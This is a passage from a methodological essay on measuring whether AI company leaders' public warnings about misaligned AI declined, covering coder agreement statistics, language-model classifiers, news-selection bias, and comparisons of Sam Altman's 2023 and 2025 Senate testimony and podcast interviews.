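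Departures can have a much larger effect. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, both left in May 2024. Suppose that in one year a company's chief executive speaks 60,000 public words and makes 6 misalignment statements. Its chief scientist and its head of safety speak 20,000 words each and make 20 and 24 such statements. The company's total is 50 statements in 100,000 words, or 0.5 per 1,000. The two specialists then leave, and nobody speaks publicly in their place. If the chief executive's counts are the same the next year, the company's total is 6 statements in 60,000 words, or 0.1 per 1,000, a drop of 80 percent.

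An analyst can remove this effect by comparing only the people who were present in both years and reporting separately on those who left. The larger fall does mean that the public now hears fewer warnings from that company, but it isn't evidence that the chief executive lost interest in the risk, which is what people usually mean when they say that AI leaders went quiet.

### Keyword lists, human coders and language models

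The easiest way to find statements is to search for keywords. For example, a search for words beginning with "align", "control" or "extinct" would find four of the ten quotations in the table: the extinction statement, Altman's denial of November 2023, OpenAI's condition for deployment, and the memo of November 2026. Only the memo is a misalignment statement under the strict definition. The search would also miss the 2015 essay passage, the plainest of the ten, because "wipes us out" contains none of the keywords.

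Two measures describe such errors. *Precision* is the share of the passages found that belong in the category, here one in four. *Recall* is the share of passages in the category that the search finds, here one in two. A longer list usually raises recall but lowers precision. Lists also go out of date, as the retreat from the term AGI showed.

Human coders can follow context, but they are slow and they disagree. A standard measure of their agreement is *Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff. It compares the disagreement the coders actually show with the disagreement that would arise if someone shuffled their answers at random:

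α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.80.

Suppose two coders answer yes or no to whether each of the ten quotations is a misalignment statement. One says yes only to the 2015 essay and the 2026 memo. The other says yes to both and also, like Galef, to the June 2015 joke. They disagree on one quotation in ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. Together they give 20 answers, 5 yes and 15 no. The chance that two answers drawn at random from those 20 will differ is (2 × 5 × 15) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.39. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.39, or about 0.75, which is below 0.80 even though the coders agree on 90 percent of the quotations.

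The correction matters more when what is being counted is rare. If two coders each find one misalignment statement in the same 100 passages, but in different passages, they agree on 98 of them and alpha is approximately zero. Misalignment statements are probably rare in most executives' speech, so percentage agreement alone shows very little about whether coders identify them consistently. Even a high alpha does not prove the coding is correct, because two coders with the same training can make the same mistake.

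Language models can classify far more text than people can. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The sample covers businesses of every kind, so the results don't show how the heads of AI companies talk, but the method could be adapted to their interviews and essays.

A keyword filter first picked out 24,189 passages that mention AI, each with two paragraphs of context on either side. The model then labeled each passage, for example as a company's use of AI or as a risk from AI, and could give it several labels. In this round it also removed some of the filter's mistakes, such as a water company's use of "ML" to mean megalitres rather than machine learning. In a second round, the model assigned each risk passage to one or more of ten kinds of risk and rated how substantive it was.

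To test the model, a person labelled 474 of the passages. For the label "risk", the model's precision was 0.82 and its recall 0.97. It did much worse at naming the kind of risk. The average overlap between its labels and the person's was 0.33, where 1 means identical sets of labels and 0 means no labels in common. Jaworski and Sutton think much of this gap arose because the model gave more complete sets of labels than the person. Still, misalignment and misuse are different kinds of risk, so a study of executives would depend on the less reliable step. None of the ten kinds is misalignment or loss of control, so the model would have to be tested on that category from scratch.

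The high recall figure is also inflated, because all the test passages had already passed the keyword filter. It leaves out anything the filter missed, such as a company writing about "intelligent systems" without using the term AI. Wherever the person and the model disagreed, someone reviewed the passage and chose the final label, which may have moved the reference labels closer to the model's. Only one person did the original labelling, so nobody can calculate an alpha for human coders to compare with the model's performance. The passages came from large companies' reports of 2023 and 2024. A study that runs from 2015 to 2026 needs test passages from the whole period, because if the model misreads older language more often, its errors alone could produce an apparent trend.

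Labelling errors distort counts most in rare categories. In the test set, the model wrongly labelled 40 of the 474 passages, about 8 percent, as describing harm that AI had already caused. Suppose a model made errors at that rate on 1,000 passages a year while finding every real misalignment statement. If the number of real statements halved from 20 to 10, the model's count would fall by only 9 percent, from about 98 to about 89. A person therefore needs to read every passage that the model puts in a rare category. Jaworski and Sutton did this for the harm category, which contained only nine passages in the full collection, and found that five described real incidents.

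Their most useful idea for a study of executives is to separate passing mentions from substantive ones. A boilerplate passage could appear in almost any report. A moderate one names an area of risk but explains no mechanism or remedy. A substantive one describes a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In 2025, 41.2 percent of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 percent were substantive on the subject. Most of the rest were moderate.

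Jaworski and Sutton emphasise the widening gap between the two figures, but both grew at similar rates. From 2023 to 2025 the share of reports mentioning AI risk rose about fourfold, from 9.8 percent, and the substantive share rose between three- and fourfold, from 1.2 percent. In this case, an analyst who looked only at passing mentions would have greatly overestimated the amount of detailed discussion but been roughly right about its growth.

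For AI executives, the count of all mentions and the count of substantive ones might not move together. The extinction statement is a passing mention by this standard. The 2015 essay explains a mechanism, though the passage in the table proposes no remedy. In the November 2026 memo, Altman and Brockman propose thresholds that AI labs should pass only after proving their safeguards. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). An executive who replaced a dozen one-line warnings with one such memo would lower the count of all mentions but raise the count of substantive ones.

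## Collecting statements without relying on what the news picked up

News archives are the easiest place to collect executives' statements, but they contain only what journalists chose to report. If journalists lose interest in AI risk, the archives will contain fewer warnings even if executives give as many as before.

### How media selection can create a decline

A simple model of media selection is:

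reported statements = statements made × share reported

Suppose executives make 40 statements about misaligned AI in each of two years, and news outlets report 50 percent of them in the first year and 20 percent in the second. An analyst who relies on the news would find 20 statements and then 8, and would conclude that they fell by 60 percent when the actual number did not change.

Selective news coverage can also hide a real decline. If executives made 40 statements one year and 20 the next, while the share that the news reported rose from 25 to 50 percent, an analyst relying on news coverage would find 10 in each year.

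Outlets may also report a larger share of statements on some topics than on others. If they report every forecast of job losses but few remarks about alignment, executives will seem to have changed the subject. Outlets seem to favour economic topics. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI.

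Counting articles instead of statements can also mislead, because many articles can repeat one statement, sometimes long afterwards. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* repeated an estimate that Amodei had given the outlet in 2025, a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". An analyst using the article's date would record this as a new warning. It is safer to count each statement once, under the date the executive made it.

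### What studies of news coverage found

News coverage changed after ChatGPT's launch in ways that probably raised the share of executives' statements about misaligned AI that got reported. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning or a risk.

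The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share containing danger-related language rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. The number of articles containing such language therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 377, mostly because coverage of AI grew so much. Explicit warnings roughly tripled as a share of all labels.

Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half of them from before the launch. AI was presented as the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the increase to worries about fraud, abuse and cheating, though broad or unspecified threats also became about twice as common. After the launch, the articles also quoted people more often and referred more to executives and political leaders.

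An executive who warned about AI in early 2023 therefore probably had an unusually good chance of making the news. If so, any comparison of later news with that period starts from an inflated figure. The study does not measure what share of warnings was reported, because it has no record of those that outlets ignored. The articles also came from Google's search engine, which may favour recent ones and so exaggerate the growth. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement.

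For a longer series, described in The Conversation, two academics searched three American newspapers (the Washington Post, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal) for articles published from 1980 to 2023 that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After removing articles centred on religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Almost none mentioned AI until 2015, but in 2023 more mentioned AI than nuclear war for the first time.

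The count mainly measures how often journalists use a word they like. An article ridiculing the idea of an AI apocalypse counts as much as one quoting an executive's warning, while an executive's calm explanation of how an AI system might escape control may not be counted. The series ends in December 2023, so it cannot show a fall after the peak.

The choice of outlets also matters. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 12,385 articles that described harms from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model sorted the harms into seven categories. In the United States, 37.3 percent of the articles covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31.1 percent covered misuse, and 20.0 percent covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

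The safety and failures category includes both misaligned AI and ordinary unreliability, and American outlets covered different parts of it depending on their politics. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on extinction and "loss of control over human civilization", while left-leaning outlets wrote about weaknesses such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails. A search limited to left-leaning outlets might therefore miss much of what executives said about losing control. The outlets rated furthest to the right supplied only 5.8 percent of the American articles in the sample.

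*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that existential threats made up at most 9.0 percent of AI risk coverage in any region. Misalignment is only one such threat, so a count of misalignment stories could easily include only a few dozen articles, and one week of heavy coverage could change the result for a whole year.

News coverage of AI also differs by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the lesson and tone of articles from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. AI stories from North America were more likely to carry a lesson of caution than those from elsewhere, by 15.1 percentage points. But North American news was also more negative about other subjects, and the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for each article's tone. If a news database adds more American newspapers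 over the years, its AI coverage will seem to become more cautionary even if no newspaper changes how it covers AI.

Paywalls make it hard to combine these studies. Ryazanov and colleagues left out the New York Times and the Washington Post because they require subscriptions, but the apocalypse count relies on those two newspapers and one other. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they selected, partly because of paywalls.

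Keyword searches cause further errors by returning irrelevant articles. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers for opinion articles about AI and got 318 results. After reading them, they judged that only 74 were really about AI.

The opposite mistake is to search for words that people were not yet using. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". Before starting to write about the subject, Nerlich had heard of "alignment" only in connection with car tyres. Many journalists probably learned the word's AI meaning at about the same time. A search for "alignment" might therefore make the warnings seem to begin in 2023, though people had been giving them in other words for years.

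### Series that reach 2025 or 2026

Most of the research stops too early to test for a decline. Nerlich's search ends in June 2023, and the newspaper study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* ends that September. The studies by Piper and Pearman and by Allaham and colleagues continue into the autumn of 2024, but they report totals for the whole period rather than a trend. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, but only up to 2024. They note that the study of AI discourse at scale "remains relatively small".

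In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) tracked Wall Street Journal coverage of AI risk, in the broadest sense, through the end of 2025. Shen searched for articles containing at least one term for AI and one for risk, such as "threat" or "fear". Their share of all articles rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025, increasing especially sharply after 2022.

The search was very loose, though. It returned an article about Harvard's endowment that mentioned AI in passing and, separately, threats to university funding. Shen reviewed 360 articles, the 20 most typical of each of 18 topics, and judged that 165 discussed harm from AI.

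Shen then used software to match the topics to the seven risk categories that Allaham and colleagues used. It gave no weight to the safety and failures category, even though the collection included the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". Any articles about losing control of AI ended up under other headings, such as misuse, so the series cannot show whether coverage of misalignment rose or fell.

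No published news series appears to count executives' misalignment statements in 2025 or 2026.

### Three resignation posts with very different audiences

The three researchers' resignation posts, which reached such different audiences, also differ in wording.

| Author and date | Views | Words | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | None in this sentence |
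| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | "the world is in peril" | Unspecified |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | "gambling with our lives" | Unspecified |

The quoted words from Leike's and Coxon's posts differ more than Lichtenberg's description, "nearly identical", suggests. Leike was complaining about a company's priorities, while Coxon went on to say that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon's blunter wording may explain some of the difference in reach. The view counts also cover different lengths of time.

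Replies to Coxon allow a closer comparison because they appeared within a day of one another, when readers' mood can hardly have changed. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several with their view counts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, in a post that had 40.2 million views. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI, and her post had about 2 million.

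Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was but saw many ways for AI to go badly. His post had 506,000 views, about one eightieth as many as Hubinger's. Hubinger's post may have drawn more views because of his senior position, but also because he did not hedge. If blunt statements generally get more attention, news archives will contain too few of the careful ones. An executive who started to hedge would then seem to have stopped talking about the risk.

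Seniority does not guarantee attention either. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling on the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. Lichtenberg counts the letter among the earlier episodes that drew a weaker political response than Coxon's post.

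The public mood seemed to change almost as abruptly. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) said that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world", although Sharma had posted his warning in February and Amodei had published his long essay on AI's dangers in January. Less than six months later, a Fox News column, *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026), described "a tidal wave of media coverage". Neither article counted anything, but someone who followed only the headlines could easily have concluded that the warnings resumed in September.

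Coxon made his clearest statement about control in a television interview, not in the viral post. According to Fox News, he said there was "hard proof that we don't know how to control them", meaning highly intelligent AI systems. Under a strict definition, that remark counts as a misalignment statement, but the viral post's "gambling with our lives" does not. Collecting only the most widely read posts would therefore miss the more relevant statement.

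### An unexplained jump in Google searches

Search data can mislead in other ways. Google Trends, a public tool that tracks the popularity of search terms, showed a sharp rise in interest in "AI risk" and "AI safety" on 5 June 2025. Interest stayed high until 1 August and returned to its earlier steady growth the next day.

The jump in interest and its later drop have no convincing explanation. People may have been responding to a European Commission consultation on rules for high-risk AI systems, but it opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and a six-week consultation would have closed about two weeks before interest dropped.

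Public curiosity rarely starts and stops so suddenly. Automated searches or a change in Google's data processing seem at least as likely as real interest, though there is no direct evidence for either. An analyst comparing June and July 2025 with the same months of 2024 could mistake the jump for a surge of public concern. Even reliable search data would only measure public curiosity, which can rise or fall when executives say nothing.

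### Better ways to collect statements

The best way to avoid media selection is to use sources that record everything an executive said on an occasion, including what journalists left out.

Full transcripts of hearings, interviews and talks include statements that the news didn't report. They also supply the number of words spoken, which is needed to calculate how often executives mention misaligned AI. But people are more likely to publish transcripts of popular appearances, so the analyst may have to transcribe recordings of the others.

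Executives' own essays and posts reach readers without a journalist choosing among them. Another reason to include them is Coxon's claim, in his thread, that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, press interviews will make executives sound calmer than they are. Their essays might do the same, since executives also write those for the public.

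Gaps in a collection of posts can also make it look as if people stopped talking about a subject. In *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how people discuss health uses of language models, the TikTok data stop in August 2024 because of a software error.

It also helps to choose the events in advance, such as every appearance before Congress and every January meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos. The analyst then reads each executive's full remarks at those events, whether or not they contain a warning. If an executive did not attend one year, the entry for that year should be recorded as missing, not zero.

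Company annual reports are a useful fixed source because companies publish them every year, whatever journalists are interested in. Jaworski and Sutton followed mentions of AI risk in UK companies' reports from 2020 to 2025, with partial data for 2026. The number of reports mentioning AI risk grew about 23-fold over those five years, but the share grew only about 15-fold, from 2.8 percent, because the collection had also expanded. A raw count can therefore exaggerate a trend even when the sources are complete.

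Where full sources are unavailable, an analyst can test what share of known statements a news search finds. In the invented example, suppose that transcripts supply 10 misalignment statements from each year, and the news search finds 5 from the first year and 2 from the second. This suggests that outlets reported 50 percent of the statements in the first year and 20 percent in the second. Dividing the 20 and 8 statements in the news by those shares gives an estimate of 40 for each year, so the apparent decline disappears. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way.

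The correction is rough because it relies on so few known statements. The estimate for the second year would have been about 27 if the search had recovered three known statements from that year instead of two, and 80 if it had recovered one.

The known statements were also probably more likely than most to reach the news, because transcripts are easiest to find for prominent occasions such as Senate hearings, which reporters attend. The test would then overestimate the share of statements reported and underestimate how many executives made. This bias need not distort the trend if it is the same every year, but it would if transcripts of obscure podcasts were much easier to find in 2026 than in 2023.

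## Allowing for who asked, and in what setting

An executive may give fewer warnings simply because fewer people ask about the risk, so even an analyst with complete transcripts needs to record what the interviewer asked as well as what the executive said.

### How fewer questions can look like less worry

Suppose an executive raises the risk of misaligned AI in 90 percent of the interviews that include a question about it and in 20 percent of those that do not. The share of all his interviews that contain a warning is then:

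share with a warning = (share that ask × 0.9) + (share that do not ask × 0.2)

If 8 of 10 interviewers ask in one year, the share is 0.72 + 0.04, or 76 percent. If 3 of 10 ask in a later year, the share is 0.27 + 0.14, or 41 percent. The share has fallen by almost half, although the executive's behaviour has not changed.

Counting prompted and volunteered warnings separately shows that the apparent decline isn't real, because the rates stay at 90 percent for prompted warnings and 20 percent for volunteered ones. To get a single figure for each year, an analyst can apply both rates to the same fixed mix of interviews. If half of the interviewers ask, the corrected share is 55 percent in both years.

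Often both the questions and the executive's readiness to warn will have changed. Suppose that in the later year he gives a warning in only 70 percent of the interviews that ask and 10 percent of those that don't, and the raw share falls 48 points to 28 percent. If 8 of 10 interviewers had still been asking, the share would have been 58 percent, so 18 points of the fall come from the executive and 30 from the change in questions. If the correction instead uses the later year's mix of interviews that ask and don't ask, the executive accounts for only 13 points (from 41 percent to 28). An analyst should therefore always state which year's mix the correction uses.

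Warnings that executives volunteer are usually a better sign of their concerns than answers to questions, but they are rarer and so harder to measure. An executive who volunteers a warning in 20 percent of interviews where nobody else raises the subject has about a one in three chance of giving none in five such interviews, so a single year without volunteered warnings is weak evidence of a decline.

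### What senators asked Altman in 2023

Altman's two Senate appearances, made two years apart in similar circumstances, are a natural test, but the hearings had very different subjects. The first, on 16 May 2023, was before a Judiciary subcommittee. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called the hearing the start of a series "intended to write the rules of AI". Altman testified alongside Marcus, who compared current AI systems to bulls in a china shop, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

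The transcript of this hearing is milder than its reputation as a high point of executives' warnings suggests. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He said his own biggest nightmare was job losses, and asked Altman what his was and whether he shared that concern.

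Altman could have corrected him, since the 2015 text was about human survival, but he talked about employment instead. He expected AI to have a significant effect on jobs, but was "very optimistic" about the jobs of the future. He also advised the senators to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and one that people had a great deal of control over.

Marcus objected that he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman named that fear only after Blumenthal invited him to respond. He said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

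CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* put "go quite wrong" in its headline and correctly reported the remark as an answer to a question about Altman's greatest fear. It took two attempts and another witness's help to get that answer, and Altman still didn't say how the harm would happen. Under the coding rules, the remark is a prompted warning of unspecified catastrophe, which counts only under the broad definition.

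Senator John Kennedy asked about extinction more bluntly, telling the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI, on purpose or by accident, to "kill all of us". He asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits. The safety tests could check, for example, whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

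That is the clearest reference to loss of control in Altman's spoken testimony. He implied the danger without stating it, so it too counts only under the broad definition. It also shows why labeling a whole answer "prompted" or "volunteered" is too crude. Kennedy raised the possibility that people using AI could kill everyone, but Altman brought up AI systems escaping. A coder should note what the question covered and mark anything in the answer that goes beyond it as volunteered.

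Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to say which capabilities should bring a model under strict licensing. Altman named the ability to manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents, but he did not mention self-replication again.

Near the end of the hearing, Altman raised future dangers without being asked about them directly. Blumenthal had asked only whether he agreed with three principles for regulation. Altman said yes, then added that the hearing had mostly dealt with current risks and that people should also discuss how to confront the challenges of more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. He was following up on a remark by Marcus, who had said shortly before that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and he credited Marcus with touching on the point.

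Under the strict definition, Altman made no misalignment statement in his spoken testimony of May 2023. The hearing is good evidence that he was willing to speak of serious harm, but it is a poor starting point for measuring a decline in warnings about misaligned AI because it included hardly any.

### What senators asked him in 2025

The hearing of 8 May 2025 had a different purpose. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) said it would examine how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation and "secure U.S. dominance". Altman testified alongside the chief executives of the chip maker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave, and Microsoft's president. No one was on the panel as a critic of the industry. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reported that all four witnesses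 urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects.

Catastrophe came up mainly in jokes and asides. In the transcript published by Lima-Strong, Senator Tim Sheehy mentioned "Terminator and Skynet", the killer robot and hostile computer network in the Terminator films, and said he slept better knowing that the witnesses were "behind the wheel". He then asked what they needed from the government, in five words or fewer, and Altman answered with a phrase about supply chains. Senator Amy Klobuchar quoted a columnist who could not tell whether AI was leading to "heaven or hell", but she asked Altman whether regulation should be based on risk, and he agreed that it should. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester spoke of making sure technology "does not take over the human" and then asked him about OpenAI's corporate structure.

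No senator directly asked Altman about an AI catastrophe before Senator Dan Sullivan's questions, late in the hearing. The earlier part of the hearing therefore provides no data on whether he answers or deflects such questions, and treating it as a zero would be a mistake.

Altman did volunteer other concerns, about companionship and privacy. After an exchange about protecting children, he asked to add that people were relying on AI more and more for life advice and emotional support, which he thought society should watch very carefully. When a senator asked how consumers could control their data, he went beyond the question and warned that AI systems would get to know people extremely well over their lives. A witness at this hearing could evidently raise a new risk if he wanted to.

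Some questions led Altman to give a different kind of warning, about regulation. He told the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, that European-style prior approval would be disastrous. Senator Brian Schatz later asked whether the industry could regulate itself for now. Altman said no, but explained that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid" that regulation "could go too far".

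Altman had raised a similar fear in 2023, when Senator Peter Welch asked about the perils of creating an AI agency. His first example was that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". That danger was the theme of the whole 2025 hearing.

### Counting risk words at the two hearings

The table shows how large the difference was by counting how often Altman used words beginning with "risk", "danger", "harm" or "safe", including compounds such as "self-harm". It covers only what he said aloud. The 2025 column runs from his opening statement to Sullivan's questions.

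| | 16 May 2023 | 8 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's words, approximately | 6,550 | 5,600 |
| "risk" | 7 | 0 |
| "danger" | 5 | 1 |
| "harm" | 7 | 0 |
| "safe" | 18 | 5 |
| Total | 37 | 6 |
| Total per 1,000 words | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| Of these, in his opening statement | 12 | 0 |

The rate fell by about 80 percent. The count omits roughly the last fifth of the 2025 hearing, but including it would be very unlikely to close the gap. If Altman spoke for a similar share of that part, he would have said about 1,500 words, and more than 30 of them would have had to be listed words to match his 2023 rate. The 2025 transcript also leaves out some filler such as "you know", which slightly raises that year's rate.

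However, these words are a poor measure of talk about misaligned AI. In 2023 Altman sometimes used "safe" when discussing children's safety, and he used "harm" when discussing violent or adult content that ChatGPT refuses to produce. Of the listed words he used, only the four in his reply to Kennedy were part of an answer about AI acting on its own. He used no word beginning with "catastroph", "extinct", "existential" or "misalign" in either column. He used forms of "align" four times in 2023, but always when discussing whose values AI should follow, so a search for that term would have wrongly counted all four.

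The only use of "danger" in 2025 was Altman's remark that it was "a little bit dangerous" to discuss AI as if it were social media, so that year's count for the word includes no warnings about an AI system.

Altman did discuss safety in 2025 when Senator John Hickenlooper asked him about independent evaluations. Altman said OpenAI was "very proud of our safety record" and that outside testers were a critical part of its process.

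Altman's opening statements are the most revealing part of the comparison, because no senator had yet asked him anything. In 2023 he used the listed words 12 times and said that AI "creates serious risks we have to work together to manage". In 2025 he used none of the words, said that Cruz's remarks had inspired him to depart from his script, and told a story about growing up with a computer in St. Louis.

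His written statement for the same hearing, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), was a little different. It said that the potential of AGI "won't be realized unless it's safe" and that AGI would "create new risk areas". An analyst would need both the written statement and the spoken testimony to see how little of this he chose to say aloud.

Altman also wrote in his statement that he was confident AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office. In 2023 he had told Senator Mazie Hirono that a licensing scheme was meant for AGI, and that the models of the day did not need one. So by his own account, the technology he had wanted licensed was now close, yet he gave its risks one short paragraph in his written statement and did not mention them in his spoken opening.

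Senators' questions cannot explain this change in the opening statements. The subject of the hearing might, since a witness invited to discuss a race with China will prepare different remarks from one invited to help write the rules. Two hearings are too few to separate the effect of the subject from a change over time.

Friendliness is a weaker explanation than it may seem. Goldman described the 2025 lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential, but senators also received Altman warmly in 2023. Senator Cory Booker called his values "compelling", Kennedy wondered whether Altman would be qualified to run a new AI agency, and Blumenthal said Altman cared "deeply and intensely". They admired him largely for taking the dangers seriously. A friendly audience can reward a warning as readily as optimism, so an analyst should record both what the audience wanted to hear and how polite it was.

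### The same interviewer a year apart

Interviews with the same host are easier to compare than hearings on different subjects. Lex Fridman, whose podcast conversations often last for hours, interviewed Altman in March 2023 and March 2024. Both times he asked about the possibility of AI escaping human control.

In 2023 Fridman raised Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Altman replied that there was some chance of this. He thought it important to acknowledge the possibility, because otherwise people would not put enough effort into preventing it.

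In 2024 Fridman asked Altman whether he was afraid of losing control of AGI itself. Altman said this was not his top worry then, though he had worried about it more at times and might again. He still thought people needed to work on the problem, but he complained that some safety researchers were so absorbed in the idea of an AI escaping that other serious risks got too little attention.

Altman treated the danger as real in both answers, so a coder who marks only whether he gave a warning would probably find no change. But he gave the danger a lower priority in 2024. A change in how often he was asked about it cannot explain this, because both answers responded to a direct question. This is some of the better evidence that Altman himself changed his emphasis.

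The two questions still don't match exactly. Fridman asked in 2023 about an argument for human extinction and in 2024 about Altman's own fear of losing control. A person can believe that a disaster is possible without it being his main worry, so Altman could have given both answers without changing his mind. A convincing study would need many pairs in which both questions use the same wording.

Altman's appearances in 2025 only partly fit the idea that general-interest and business interviews bring out fewer warnings than long conversations with a technical host. When he made his Manhattan Project comparison on a general-interest podcast, he left it unclear whether he feared misaligned AI. But at a Federal Reserve conference in July, before an audience mostly from banking, he listed people losing control of a superintelligent system among his worries.

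The clearer statement thus came from the financial setting. Two appearances are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the type of outlet is a poor guide to what the guest was asked, so the analyst has to check each interviewer's questions and when they came. A banker may use the last question to ask what worries the guest most, while a host may spend three hours on product launches without raising the subject.

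### Did executives choose easier settings?

An executive who wanted to talk less about misaligned AI could avoid the people who ask about it, by turning down news interviews in favour of long podcasts, choosing sympathetic hosts, or publishing on the company's own channels. There appears to be no published count of AI executives' appearances by type of host, so it is unclear whether many executives did this.

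OpenAI's own podcast is a suggestive example. It launched in June 2025 with Altman as the first guest, and a company's employee or contractor is unlikely to question its chief executive as a reporter would. But Altman was already talking to podcasters for hours in early 2023, so he did not take up long podcasts later to avoid tougher interviews.

A shift towards personal and company channels is also ambiguous evidence that executives retreated from discussing misaligned AI. A speaker who controls the format can leave a danger out, but he can also describe it at greater length than an interviewer would allow. Altman published one of his plainest warnings about misaligned AI on his own blog in 2015.

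A study could test whether executives avoid hosts who ask about loss of control by comparing executives interviewed by the same hosts. Suppose the share of Altman's interviews that include a question about it falls from 80 to 30 percent. If the hosts who interviewed him in the first year still ask Amodei and Hassabis the question but no longer have Altman as a guest, he may be avoiding them. If those hosts have stopped asking all their guests, the drop comes from their choice of questions.

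Even the first pattern would not be conclusive, because hosts also choose their guests. Declined invitations would be better evidence, but they rarely become public. The analyst might ask regular interviewers whom they invited, and should record the answer as unknown if they don't reply.

### When correcting for setting hides a retreat

The main difficulty is that executives help to choose their settings. The invented executive's share of interviews with a warning fell from 76 to 41 percent, and the correction brings both years to 55 percent, as if nothing had changed. That result is right if interviewers lost interest on their own. But if he began refusing interviews with anyone likely to ask about the risk, the correction removes the behaviour the study was meant to detect.

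Statisticians call a step of this kind a *mediator*, something through which a cause produces its effect. Here the executive's wish to avoid the subject leads him to choose other interviewers, which leads to fewer warnings. Adjusting for the interviewers excludes this effect, so it can erase part of a real retreat from the subject, whereas adjusting for a setting that other people determine removes a distortion.

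Most settings lie in between. At a Senate hearing, the committee picks the subject, the other witnesses and the questions, but Altman decides whether to accept the invitation, what to say in his opening statement and how far to go beyond each question. Adjusting for the senators' questions is therefore reasonable, but adjusting for every difference between the two hearings would also remove the effects of his own choices.

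An analyst should report both the raw and the corrected figure whenever the mix of settings changes and the executive had some say in it. The raw figure shows how often he gave warnings in the appearances that took place. The corrected figure estimates how often he would have given them if the mix of questions had stayed the same. If the two move together, the setting matters little. If only the raw figure falls, the analyst needs to find out who changed the setting before concluding either that the executive went quiet or that people stopped asking him.

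One figure is enough in simpler cases. If the mix of questions and occasions stays nearly the same, the raw figure will do, because there is little to correct. If someone else imposed the setting, as when a court orders an executive to testify, the corrected figure is the fairer measure of the executive's willingness to warn. But executives are almost never made to appear on podcasts or at conferences and product launches, which account for a large part of what the heads of AI companies say in public.

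## Counting statements, and what existing counts show

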